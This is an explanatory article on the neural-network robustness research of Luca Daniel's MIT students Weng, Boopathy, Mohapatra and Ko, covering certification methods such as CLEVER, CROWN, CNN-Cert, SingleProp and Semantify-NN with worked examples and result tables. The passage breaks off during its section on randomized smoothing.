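# Luca Daniel's students in neural network robustness: Weng, Boopathy, Mohapatra and Ko

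## Who the students were, and the method they started from

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change to the image too small for a person to notice can change the predicted class. An adversarial perturbation is a change of this kind chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. A network is robust at a given input if no small perturbation changes its prediction. Testing a network with known attacks cannot prove that it is robust, because a better attack might succeed where those failed. From about 2016 Luca Daniel, a professor at MIT, and a handful of students worked on proving robustness instead.

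Daniel shares the Computational Prototyping Group with Jacob White, and several of its students at the time were working on magnetic resonance imaging hardware or electrical power networks. Four others did much of the robustness work: Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng, Akhilan Boopathy, Jeet Mohapatra and Ching-Yun (Irene) Ko. Only Weng and Ko took their doctorates under Daniel. MIT's library lists Daniel as the adviser for Weng's *Evaluating robustness of neural networks* (2020) and Ko's *Understanding and Improving Representational Robustness of Machine Learning Models* (2024). Boopathy worked with Daniel as an undergraduate and then took a PhD under Ila Fiete. According to Boopathy's personal page, the PhD dates from 2025 and Boopathy is now a founder at Kuai, building training algorithms for foundation models.

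Mohapatra wrote a graduate thesis under Daniel, *Generalizing Robustness Verification for Machine Learning* (2021). Mohapatra's doctorate, which the commencement list of MIT (2026) dates to February 2026, is about steering generative models, and the defence notice for *Navigating Generative Vector Fields* (2026) names Tommi Jaakkola as the only supervisor. An older page by Jaakkola lists Mohapatra as co-advised without naming the other adviser, who may have been Daniel, though the record does not show it. The group's current page at MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, lists Mohapatra among recent PhD graduates and gives no employer.

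| Name | Level of study with Daniel | Thesis and year | Doctoral adviser | Latest documented position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng | PhD | *Evaluating robustness of neural networks* (PhD, 2020) | Luca Daniel | Assistant professor, UC San Diego |
| Akhilan Boopathy | Undergraduate | MIT doctorate, 2025 | Ila Fiete | Founder at Kuai |
| Jeet Mohapatra | Graduate thesis before the PhD | *Generalizing Robustness Verification for Machine Learning* (2021); *Navigating Generative Vector Fields* (PhD, 2026) | Tommi Jaakkola | PhD graduate, MIT (2026) |
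| Ching-Yun (Irene) Ko | PhD | *Understanding and Improving Representational Robustness of Machine Learning Models* (2024) | Luca Daniel | PhD graduate, MIT (2024) |

### Attacks and certificates

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the basic definitions, which the group's later papers reuse. For an input x₀ that the network assigns to class c, the margin against a rival class t is the score of c minus the score of t. The prediction holds against t as long as the margin stays positive. An ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every input within distance ε of it. This distance is the largest change to any single pixel under ℓ∞, the straight-line distance under ℓ2, and the sum of all the changes under ℓ1. The minimum adversarial distortion is the distance from x₀ to the nearest input with a different prediction.

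An attack searches for an input that changes the prediction. If it finds one at distance 0.3, the minimum distortion is at most 0.3, but there might be a closer one, such as at 0.2. A certificate is a proof that no input within distance ε changes the prediction, so it gives a lower bound on the minimum distortion. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a method can complete the proof.

Computing the minimum distortion exactly is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Most of the networks in question are of this kind. Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, can take several hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always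 get within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the minimum ℓ1 distortion, where n is the number of neurons. So although a fast method can guarantee that its bound is valid, it can't guarantee in general that the bound is close to the minimum.

### Linear relaxation, with an example

The group's fast methods rest on linear relaxation, which encloses each nonlinear function in the network between two linear ones. Suppose that, as the network's input ranges over the ball, the input z to some ReLU stays between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron passes z through unchanged. If u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Neither case needs any approximation. The difficulty comes from neurons with l below 0 and u above 0, because the bend in the function then falls inside the range. For these neurons,

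uz/(u − l) ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin.

To bound the margin from below, start at the last layer. Where a neuron's output enters the margin with a positive weight, put its lower line in its place; where the weight is negative, use the upper line. The margin now has a lower bound that is linear in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the substitution layer by layer carries the bound back to the input, where it takes the form a·x + b. The minimum of a linear function over a ball needs no search. It equals

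a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖q is the dual of ℓp, which for an ℓ∞ ball is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A positive result is a certificate. A binary search over ε then finds the certified radius, and each trial value of ε requires recomputing l and u for every neuron, starting from the first layer.

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two neurons and the margin

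m = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂) + 2.

At the point (1, 0) both neurons receive 1, their outputs cancel, and m is 2. If each input can move by up to 0.8 (an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.8), each neuron's input ranges from l = −0.6 to u = 2.6.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest valid method, bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron outputs at least 0 and the second at most 2.6, so m is at least 0 − 2.6 + 2 = −0.6, which proves nothing. This bound combines two extremes that cannot occur together, since the second neuron outputs 2.6 only at x₁ = 1.8 and x₂ = −0.8, where the first outputs 1.

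Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs that the two neurons share. Both lines have slope 2.6/3.2 = 0.8125. The first neuron enters with a plus sign and gets the lower line, 0.8125(x₁ + x₂). The second enters with a minus sign and gets the upper line, 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.6). On subtraction the x₁ terms cancel:

m ≥ 1.625x₂ + 1.5125.

At the centre of the ball, the right-hand side is 1.5125. The coefficients are 0 and 1.625, so their ℓ1 norm is 1.625, and the right-hand side's minimum over the ball is 1.5125 − 0.8 × 1.625, or about 0.21. This lower bound is positive, so the prediction is provably safe. The margin's true minimum is 0.4, at (1, −0.8).

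As the ball grows, the linear bound falls to zero at a radius of about 0.89, and the interval arithmetic bound does so at 0.5. The true margin stays positive until the radius reaches 1, where it is zero at the point (1, −1). Between 0.89 and 1, the network is safe but the linear method cannot prove it. A small certified radius may therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the bound is loose, and you can't tell which from the radius alone.

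### Weng and CLEVER

Weng earned two degrees in electrical engineering at National Taiwan University and did some research on filters for high-speed digital circuits. According to the Computational Prototyping Group's student page, Weng then worked at MIT on uncertainty quantification for silicon photonic circuits from September 2013 to September 2016. Uncertainty quantification measures how far a system's output can vary when its parameters do, so it was reasonable preparation for studying the same question in neural networks. Weng began moving into machine learning in September 2016 with work on robust regression and matrix factorization, followed by adversarial robustness.

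The first result was CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues presented in January 2018. It starts from the guarantee that if the margin can fall by at most L per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero at any distance less than margin/L. Within a ball, L is the maximum dual norm of the margin's gradient. In the two-neuron example, the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 2 wherever at least one neuron is active, so the guaranteed radius is 2/2 = 1, which is the true radius.

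An ImageNet picture has 150,528 input dimensions, so nobody can search the ball for the largest gradient in a real network. CLEVER estimates it by sampling. In the experiments, it drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points and kept the largest gradient norm from each. Extreme value theory restricts the limiting distribution of such maxima to three families, one of which, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits that distribution to the 500 maxima and uses its upper end as L.

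Sampling made the CLEVER score feasible for large ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which are far too large for exact solvers. A true lower bound can never exceed the distortion of a successful attack. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the average ℓ2 score was 0.072, below the average distortion of 0.195 that the strong Carlini–Wagner attack needed. But when attacks targeted the least likely class, the score exceeded the distortion of a successful ℓ2 attack on 25% of the images for Inception-v3 and 4% for ResNet-50 and MobileNet. On one defended network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average score for that kind of target was 3.312, although the attack had succeeded at an average distortion of 2.349.

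In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. If a staircase function in front of a fragile network rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels, the network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. CLEVER's samples all land where the function is flat, so the score is as high as the method allows. CLEVER's theory excludes staircases because it assumes a limit on how steep the function gets, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which satisfy that assumption. Random samples will still almost always miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have the same effect, and the user gets no warning.

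In October 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers who have full access to the network and know what it does to its input. Such a designer can use backward pass differentiable approximation, a known technique that runs the rounding step as usual but ignores it when computing gradients. They tested this technique on a 121-layer network with 100 ImageNet images, using the second-ranked class as the target. The average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 after reducing each colour channel to 3 bits, and 0.115 after JPEG compression, so the masked gradients no longer inflated the score.

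The same paper added a second-order score, which uses the curvature of the margin as well as its slope. The gains were mixed. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the new score was larger than the original for 82% of images when the target was the second-ranked class, but for only 24% when the target was random.

The reply deals with the staircase only if the user knows it is there. It does not answer the general objection, which Weng's group had already accepted. Their paper on ReLU networks, from the same month as Goodfellow's note, describes CLEVER as an estimate "without certificates" and aims to provide certificates.

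### Fast-Lin, CROWN and PROVEN

That paper's main algorithm, Fast-Lin, uses the relaxation from the worked example, with parallel lines above and below each uncertain ReLU. On networks small enough for Reluplex, Weng and colleagues found that the true minimum distortion was two to three times the certified radius. Their algorithms ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. On larger networks, they compared their radii with those from linear programming, a slower way to solve a similar relaxation. The radii usually differed by around 10% and never by more than 35%, and their algorithms were 33 to 14,000 times faster. They took tens of seconds on one processor core for a network with seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons.

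A companion algorithm, Fast-Lip, divides the margin by its steepest slope, as CLEVER does, but uses a proven upper bound on that slope instead of a sampled estimate. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, this certified a much smaller average ℓ2 radius than Fast-Lin did, 0.004 against 0.059.

Parallel lines are convenient but not required, because any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, used this freedom in CROWN, which includes Fast-Lin as a special case. For each uncertain neuron, CROWN uses a slope of 1 if u is at least |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Its certified radii were 19 to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on the seven-layer CIFAR-10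 network, but it took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to compute them.

The rule is a heuristic, because choosing the smallest area at each neuron does not guarantee the best bound at the output. In the two-neuron example, the rule selects slope 1 for the first neuron, and the lower bound on the margin drops from about 0.21 to 0.1. Averaged over test images, though, the rule clearly improved the bounds.

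CROWN also handles activation functions other than ReLU, such as tanh, sigmoid and arctan. These curve one way below zero and the other way above it, so a suitable tangent or a chord between the end points gives a valid bounding line on each side. Zhang and colleagues put the extra computing time at about 20%. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average certified ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169. With pixel values scaled to a range of width 1, that is less than half of one step in an 8-bit colour channel, and CROWN still could not prove most of whatever robustness the network had.

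A worst-case certificate covers every input in the ball, including inputs that ordinary noise would almost never produce. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, December 2018) instead assumes that the perturbation is random with a known kind of distribution, either Gaussian with mean zero or independent and bounded in each input. The linear lower bound never exceeds the margin, so the probability that the margin is positive is at least the probability that the linear bound is positive. For a linear function of random noise, that second probability has a closed-form bound.

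In the two-neuron example, linear relaxation no longer certifies the prediction at radius 0.95, because its lower bound on the margin, roughly 1.526x₂ + 1.313, is negative when x₂ is below about −0.86. But if x₂ varies uniformly between −0.95 and 0.95, that happens less than 5% of the time, so the prediction still holds with a probability of at least 95%.

On real networks, Weng and colleagues required a probability of 99.99%, and the certified radius grew by up to 78.9% over the worst-case figure on small networks and up to 32.8% on large ones. This takes almost no extra computation, since Fast-Lin or CROWN has already produced the linear bounds. The guarantee suits the kinds of noise the paper mentions, such as rounding of the data or background disturbance. It is worth much less against an attacker, who does not draw perturbations at random and will look for the one case in ten thousand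 that the certificate leaves out.

Weng and Huan Zhang, who was at UC Davis and then UCLA, are equal lead authors on CLEVER, Fast-Lin and CROWN, so these methods are only partly the product of Daniel's group. Weng's 2020 thesis brings them together with PROVEN and with CNN-Cert, the version for convolutional networks that Boopathy worked on. In it, Weng describes them all as ways to quantify robustness against both adversarial and non-adversarial perturbations. According to Weng's homepage, the next post was an assistant professorship in UC San Diego's Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute, with an affiliation to the Computer Science and Engineering Department. The homepage lists robustness verification and AI safety among Weng's research areas.

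## Boopathy: certifying convolutional networks and training robust ones

Fast-Lin and CROWN treat every layer of a network as fully connected, although most image classifiers of the time were convolutional. Akhilan Boopathy worked on this problem as an undergraduate. Boopathy's 2018–2019 project under Daniel was titled *Analysis and Quantification of the Robustness of Neural Networks*, according to *Akhilan Boopathy*, a page from MIT's undergraduate research programme, SuperUROP. In the abstract, Boopathy wrote that in critical applications, networks vulnerable to attack could cause "fatal accidents and/or unfair discrimination", and proposed to look for stronger guarantees than existing ones.

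### CNN-Cert

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and applies the same weights at every position. Fast-Lin and CROWN require the layer to be written as one large matrix, but nearly all of that matrix is zeros. For a 28 × 28 image and a single 3 × 3 filter, the output has 26 × 26 = 676 values, so the matrix has 676 × 784, or about 530,000, entries. At most 6,084 of these are nonzero, all copies of the same nine weights, so a verifier that multiplies such matrices layer after layer spends most of its time multiplying by zero.

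*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) keeps the convolutions instead. It encloses each activation function between two lines and chooses between them by the sign of the filter weight, as Fast-Lin does. Multiplying each weight by the slope of its line gives new weights that cover the same 3 × 3 window. The bound is therefore also a convolution, except that its weights vary from place to place because the slopes do. Combining it with the convolution in the layer before gives another convolution with a wider window (5 × 5 for two 3 × 3 filters). Repeating this back to the input gives a bound that involves only the patch of the image that can affect the neuron.

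The patch grows with every layer, so the speedup shrinks in deeper networks. For m layers of n filters, each k × k, and an r × r input, Boopathy and colleagues estimate that CNN-Cert's running time is on the order of r²m⁶k⁴n³, compared with r⁶m²n³ for the equivalent fully connected network. The speedup is therefore on the order of (r/(mk))⁴. With r = 28 and k = 3, this is about 30 for four layers and less than 2 for eight.

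Real networks have other parts as well. Batch normalisation, once training is over, only multiplies and shifts each value by fixed amounts, so the linear bounds pass through it exactly. A residual block adds its input to its output, which adds 1 to the matching coefficients of the bound. Max pooling keeps the largest value in a small group, and this needs a relaxation of its own. For two inputs that each range from 0 to 1, CNN-Cert uses

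(x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ max(x₁, x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/2.

The gap between the two sides is 1/2 everywhere. For a group of four such inputs, it is 3/4.

Boopathy and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, mostly with ten random test images per network. Some of the averages for ℓ∞ perturbations are below. The attack distance is the size of the smallest successful perturbation an attack found.

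| Network | Neurons | CNN-Cert radius | Fast-Lin radius | Attack distance | CNN-Cert time | Fast-Lin time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 8,680 | 0.0491 | 0.0406 | 0.1488 | 2.3 s | 9.0 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 34,720 | 0.0340 | 0.0291 | 0.1494 | 17.3 s | 173.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 19,100 | 0.0042 | 0.0036 | 0.0229 | 15.1 s | 78.0 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 29,360 | 0.0042 | 0.0037 | 0.0172 | 20.9 s | 169.3 s |

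On the first of these networks, a method that solves the dual of a linear program certified a radius of 0.0456 and took 853 seconds, 366 times as long as CNN-Cert. CNN-Cert's larger radii come from choosing the lower line adaptively, as CROWN does, not from the convolutions. On an eight-layer ReLU network, CNN-Cert and CROWN certified the same radii, but CNN-Cert was 2.5 to 11.4 times faster. For tanh, CNN-Cert used tighter lines than CROWN and certified radii up to 260% larger.

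CNN-Cert's largest speed-up over Fast-Lin was 17-fold, on a three-layer network, but this version of Fast-Lin multiplies all the zeros. Boopathy and colleagues also wrote a version that skips them. CNN-Cert was still 25 times faster than that version on the smallest network, but only 1.4 to 5 times faster on most of the mid-sized ones, and it was slower on two of the three largest, with 58,240 and 76,400 neurons. CNN-Cert mainly added the ability to certify pooling, batch normalisation and residual blocks, which Fast-Lin could not handle.

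The certificates became very weak as networks grew. On a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, the certified radius was 0.0371, while the true minimum distortion, which Reluplex could compute exactly, was 0.0830. On a seven-layer Tiny ImageNet network, CNN-Cert certified a radius of 0.0003 after an hour and a half, while the attack needed a perturbation of 0.4773, so the true minimum distortion could be anywhere between the two.

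This matters for one use that Boopathy and colleagues suggested, searching for more robust architectures. They noticed that removing the pooling layers from LeNet, a classic digit classifier, raised the certified radius from 0.0120 to 0.0273. But the attack distance fell from 0.1705 to 0.1240. The pooled network may well be the more robust one, and its small certified radius may reflect the loose bound on max pooling. Batch normalisation, by contrast, lowered both the certified radius and the attack distance.

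### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved much since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, came from a team advised by Huan Zhang, Weng's co-author on CROWN. Like CROWN, it carries linear bounds backwards through the network, but it tunes their slopes by gradient ascent instead of setting them by a fixed rule. It also splits uncertain neurons into cases, a technique called branch and bound.

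In the two-neuron example, linear relaxation alone could not certify the prediction at radius 0.95, but splitting on the second neuron, whose input is x₁ − x₂, makes this possible. If this input is negative, the neuron outputs 0 and the margin is at least 2. If it is positive, the neuron outputs exactly x₁ − x₂. With x₁ + x₂ as the lower line for the first neuron, the margin is then at least 2x₂ + 2, which is 0.1 at worst. The margin is positive in both cases, so the prediction holds. However, each further split can double the number of cases, and the competition sets a time limit for each problem.

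One of its oldest problem sets uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and the time limit is now 116 seconds. Other sets use residual networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 17 to 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The team that proposed these left out the images that plain CROWN could certify, to make the task harder. The largest network, an ImageNet classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change.

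Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. One problem set consists of two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers each, because its proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. In the problems about text, a language model first turns each sentence into a vector, but the tools don't verify the language model. They verify only a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons that reads a 30-number vector. Deterministic verification is therefore realistic for small controllers and some mid-sized image classifiers, especially ones trained with verification in mind, but it is still far from being able to verify a large language model.

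A verifier's code may also have bugs, so its answer is not automatically a proof. Kaulen and colleagues describe two problem sets meant mainly to catch such bugs. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one.

### Interpretation maps as a defence

Boopathy's next two papers were attempts to train more robust networks. The first starts from interpretation maps, which give each part of an image a number for how much it contributed to a class's score. In a class activation map, the kind Boopathy used most, these numbers add up to the score, apart from a fixed scaling factor. The network's last convolutional layer records how strongly each of its features appears at each location, and the map's value at each location is a weighted sum of those strengths.

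Earlier researchers had found that an attacker could change the prediction while leaving the map nearly intact. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, replied that this is easy only if you look at the map for a single class. Suppose a network gives a picture of a monkey a score of 8 for "monkey" and 3 for "fish". To get the answer "fish", an attacker must close the gap of 5 by lowering the first score, raising the second, or both. An attacker who has to preserve only the monkey map can simply raise the fish score. But when a score changes, the entries of its map must change by at least as much in total, so the two maps together must change by at least 5, however large the perturbation. In general, the average ℓ1 change over the two maps is at least half the original margin.

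The proof is correct, but it uses little more than the fact that the maps add up to the scores. It does not imply that a person would notice the change, because an attacker can spread a total change of 5 thinly over the whole map. Boopathy and colleagues found, however, that the change is hard to suppress in practice. On CIFAR-10, they designed attacks to fool the classifier while changing the maps as little as possible, then raised the limit on perturbation size by 60%. The two-class measure changed about a third as much as the one-class measure did.

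To turn this into a defence, they added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss on the clean image + γ × (largest change in the maps under a small perturbation).

A defender doesn't know which wrong class the attacker will choose, so the penalty covers the maps of all wrong classes and weights each map by the probability that the network gives its class on the perturbed image. The paper proposes two versions of the method. *Int* searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most. *Int2* searches for the one that most damages the classification, then penalises the change it causes in the maps. Unlike standard adversarial training, neither version directly trains the network to label perturbed images correctly.

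The table gives the percentage of 200 test images that each network classified correctly under a 200-step gradient attack. The perturbation size in training was 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Dataset | Perturbation in test | Adversarial training | Int | Int2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 98.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
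| MNIST | 0.3 | 89.0 | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 72.0 | 73.5 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | none | 79.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 8/255 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 26.5 |

The new penalty worked best against perturbations larger than those used in training. Against perturbations of the size used in training, adversarial training did better than the penalty on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, the penalty's gain in robustness came with a 13-point drop in accuracy on clean images.

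The CIFAR-10 result also depends on the network. On the residual network in the table, a penalty on the true class's map alone reached only 6.5% at 8/255, which supports the two-class theory. But on a smaller network, adversarial training reached 28.5%, the one-class penalty 26.5% and Int 21.5%. Penalising changes in the maps can help, but these results don't establish that the two-class measure is the reason.

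None of these figures is a certificate, so a better attack could still lower them. Boopathy and colleagues checked for masked gradients, the problem that Goodfellow had raised about CLEVER, and found that accuracy fell as the attacks got larger and longer, as expected when gradients aren't masked. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives some support for the general idea, reporting that forcing a network's gradients to be interpretable makes the network more robust. That study came before Boopathy's paper and used a different method, so it isn't a test of Int or Int2.

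### SingleProp

Certified training aims to produce networks that a verifier can later prove robust, by computing bounds on the scores during training and penalising the network when those bounds are bad. The established method that needed the least computation was interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval arithmetic from the two-neuron example. IBP carries a lower and an upper limit through the network at every step, which adds two forward passes to the ordinary one.

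In *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021) reduced the two passes to one by assuming that each neuron's range is centred on its value z for the clean image. Training computes z anyway, so only the half-width v needs an extra pass. The half-width is ε at the input, and each linear layer multiplies it by the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU leaves v unchanged if the whole range is positive and sets it to 0 if the whole range is negative. If the range includes 0, the simpler of two variants sets v to (z + v)/2.

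In the two-neuron example at radius 0.8, each neuron has z = 1 and v = 1.6, so its input ranges from −0.6 to 2.6. After the ReLU, the half-width is 1.3, and SingleProp takes the range to be 1 ± 1.3, or −0.3 to 2.3. The true range is 0 to 2.6, so the estimate has the right width but is 0.3 too low, and it can't serve as a proof. This is acceptable for training, because certifying a new image requires running a real verifier after training anyway.

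At the last layer, the method lowers the correct class's score by its v and raises every other score by its own v. The regulariser is the amount by which this worst case increases the loss. Based on the number of passes, training should take twice as long as ordinary training, while IBP should take three times as long. In the experiments, SingleProp was 1.54 to 2.24 times faster than IBP, and Boopathy and colleagues report that it reduces memory use by a factor of 1.5.

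SingleProp training gave a certified accuracy a few points lower than IBP training did. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier can certify. With IBP as the verifier, a small MNIST network at ε = 0.3 reached 82.9% after SingleProp training and 84.8% after IBP training. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 24.5% and 26.0% on a small network, and 21.9% and 25.7% on a large one. CROWN-IBP, which adds CROWN's bounds during training, reached 29.2% on the small CIFAR-10 network but takes about nine times as long as IBP. After ordinary or adversarial training, IBP could not certify any images on the small MNIST network at ε = 0.1 or above, partly because its bounds are loose on networks not trained for them.

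IBP could also do better than it did here. Its developers had reported 32.0% on CIFAR-10, using an exact verifier and 3,200 passes through the training data, whereas Boopathy and colleagues were limited to 350. SingleProp makes sense when computing power is the main constraint. Even the best of these CIFAR-10 networks, however, left about two-thirds of the images without a certificate. Boopathy and colleagues also warned of "a false sense of security" if users assume a certificate covers more kinds of change than the one it was computed for.

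### Doctoral work and Kuai

Boopathy then moved from robustness to generalisation, meaning how well a network does on data it has not seen. A 2023 paper, *Model-Agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, is part of a line of work on how much a designer must build into a network for it to generalise from a fixed amount of data. ML Anthology's page *Boopathy, Akhilan* lists 15 publications. Daniel is an author of every one up to 2021, and Ila Fiete is an author of every one from 2022 on.

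Boopathy's PhD thesis, *Towards High-Dimensional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), develops that question. The data a network needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions of a task. One remedy Boopathy studies is to build the network from modules. If a task breaks down into simpler parts, each module has to learn only its own part. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that using a task's modular structure can significantly improve generalisation.

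Boopathy says the aim at Kuai is to make the development of foundation models "faster and more cost-effective". SingleProp was meant to do something similar for certified training, but nothing on Boopathy's page connects the company's work to robustness.

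## Mohapatra: image changes people recognise, and the costs of smoothing

A camera may tilt when photographing a road sign, or evening light may tint the image. ℓp balls describe such changes poorly, but most of the certificates so far cover only ℓp balls. Mohapatra's June 2021 Master of Engineering thesis first addresses these changes with a method called Semantify-NN, then covers randomized smoothing, which can certify networks too large for linear relaxation.

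### Semantify-NN

A semantic perturbation is a meaningful change to an image, such as a rotation or a shift in hue. Even a slight one can change some pixels greatly. For example, a small rotation of a white digit on a black background can switch pixels along its edge from black to white. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and a 60° turn changes a pure red pixel, with red, green and blue values of (1, 0, 0), to yellow, (1, 1, 0), raising its green value from the minimum to the maximum. CNN-Cert's ℓ∞ radius of 0.0042 on CIFAR-10 networks would allow the red pixel a hue shift of only about 0.25°.

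A ball large enough to contain the shifted image would also contain countless images whose pixels change independently, including pictures of something else. But a hue shift has only one free parameter, so Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) made that parameter the input in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. They added layers in front of the network that compute the altered image from the size of the change, ε, with the original image stored as constants in those layers.

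Brightness is the simplest example. Adding ε to a pixel of value 0.3 and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1 gives

relu(0.3 + ε) − relu(ε − 0.7).

This is a small ReLU network, so an existing verifier can process it together with the classifier. Every pixel depends on the same ε, and the linear bounds preserve this dependence, as they did for the shared inputs in the two-neuron example. Hue needs a few more ReLUs, because each colour channel rises, stays level and falls as the hue moves around the colour wheel.

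Rotation is harder. Each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. The weight of any one original pixel is zero at most angles but can rise as high as 1 within a very narrow range of angles, so no pair of straight lines closely fits the weight over a wide range of angles.

Mohapatra and colleagues also proved that, however good the lines are, if linear relaxation certifies a set of images in a single pass, it also certifies every average of those images. The average of an upright 1 and a 1 lying on its side is a cross, and there is no reason to expect a network to classify a cross as a 1. One pass therefore can't cover a wide range of angles, even if the network is right at every angle.

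The remedy is to split the range. Explicit splitting runs the verifier separately on each piece, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of pieces. A few pieces were enough for colour changes, but rotation needed about 40,000. Implicit splitting takes less computation. It finds each neuron's input range for every piece, merges these into one range per neuron, and then builds a single set of bounding lines for all the pieces. For rotation, the final method combined the two, with 100 implicit pieces inside each explicit interval of half a degree.

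The table gives some of the average certified changes over 200 test images. The baseline gives each pixel its own range and does not account for how pixels change together. The last column gives the smallest change at which a grid search found a wrong answer. Lightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Change | Network | Baseline | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
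| Hue | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Hue | Traffic signs, fully connected | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Lightness | Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Rotation | MNIST, convolutional | – | 0.17° | 43.3° | 48.0° |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10, convolutional | – | 0.008° | 10.7° | 30.8° |
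| Rotation | Traffic signs, fully connected | – | 0.04° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

The true limit lies between the last two columns, which are close together for hue and lightness, so those certificates are close to the best possible. A hue shift of 108° turns red into a yellowish green. For rotation on CIFAR-10, the angle found by the attack is still three times the certified angle.

Splitting works this well because there is only one parameter. With 100 pieces per parameter, two parameters need 10,000 combinations and three need a million. The only continuous pair the paper certifies is brightness with contrast. There are finitely many whole-pixel shifts and square patches that hide part of the image, so Mohapatra and colleagues checked every case, which took at most 1.4 seconds on average. *OccRob* (2023) later introduced a dedicated solver for patches, which covers more kinds of them.

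Such a certificate also covers only the formula in the extra layers. The rotation formula turns a finished image about its centre and fills the corners by extending the border. A photograph from a tilted camera has real scenery in its corners, so the certificate doesn't strictly apply to it.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the size limits of linear relaxation by never looking inside the network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

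r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among networks that give a class 90% of the votes at some image, the one that loses those votes fastest as the image moves has a flat boundary 1.28σ away. Noise carries the image across that boundary 10% of the time. If an attacker moves the image to the boundary, half the noisy copies fall on each side and the class loses its majority. Any other network with the same vote share keeps its majority for at least that distance.

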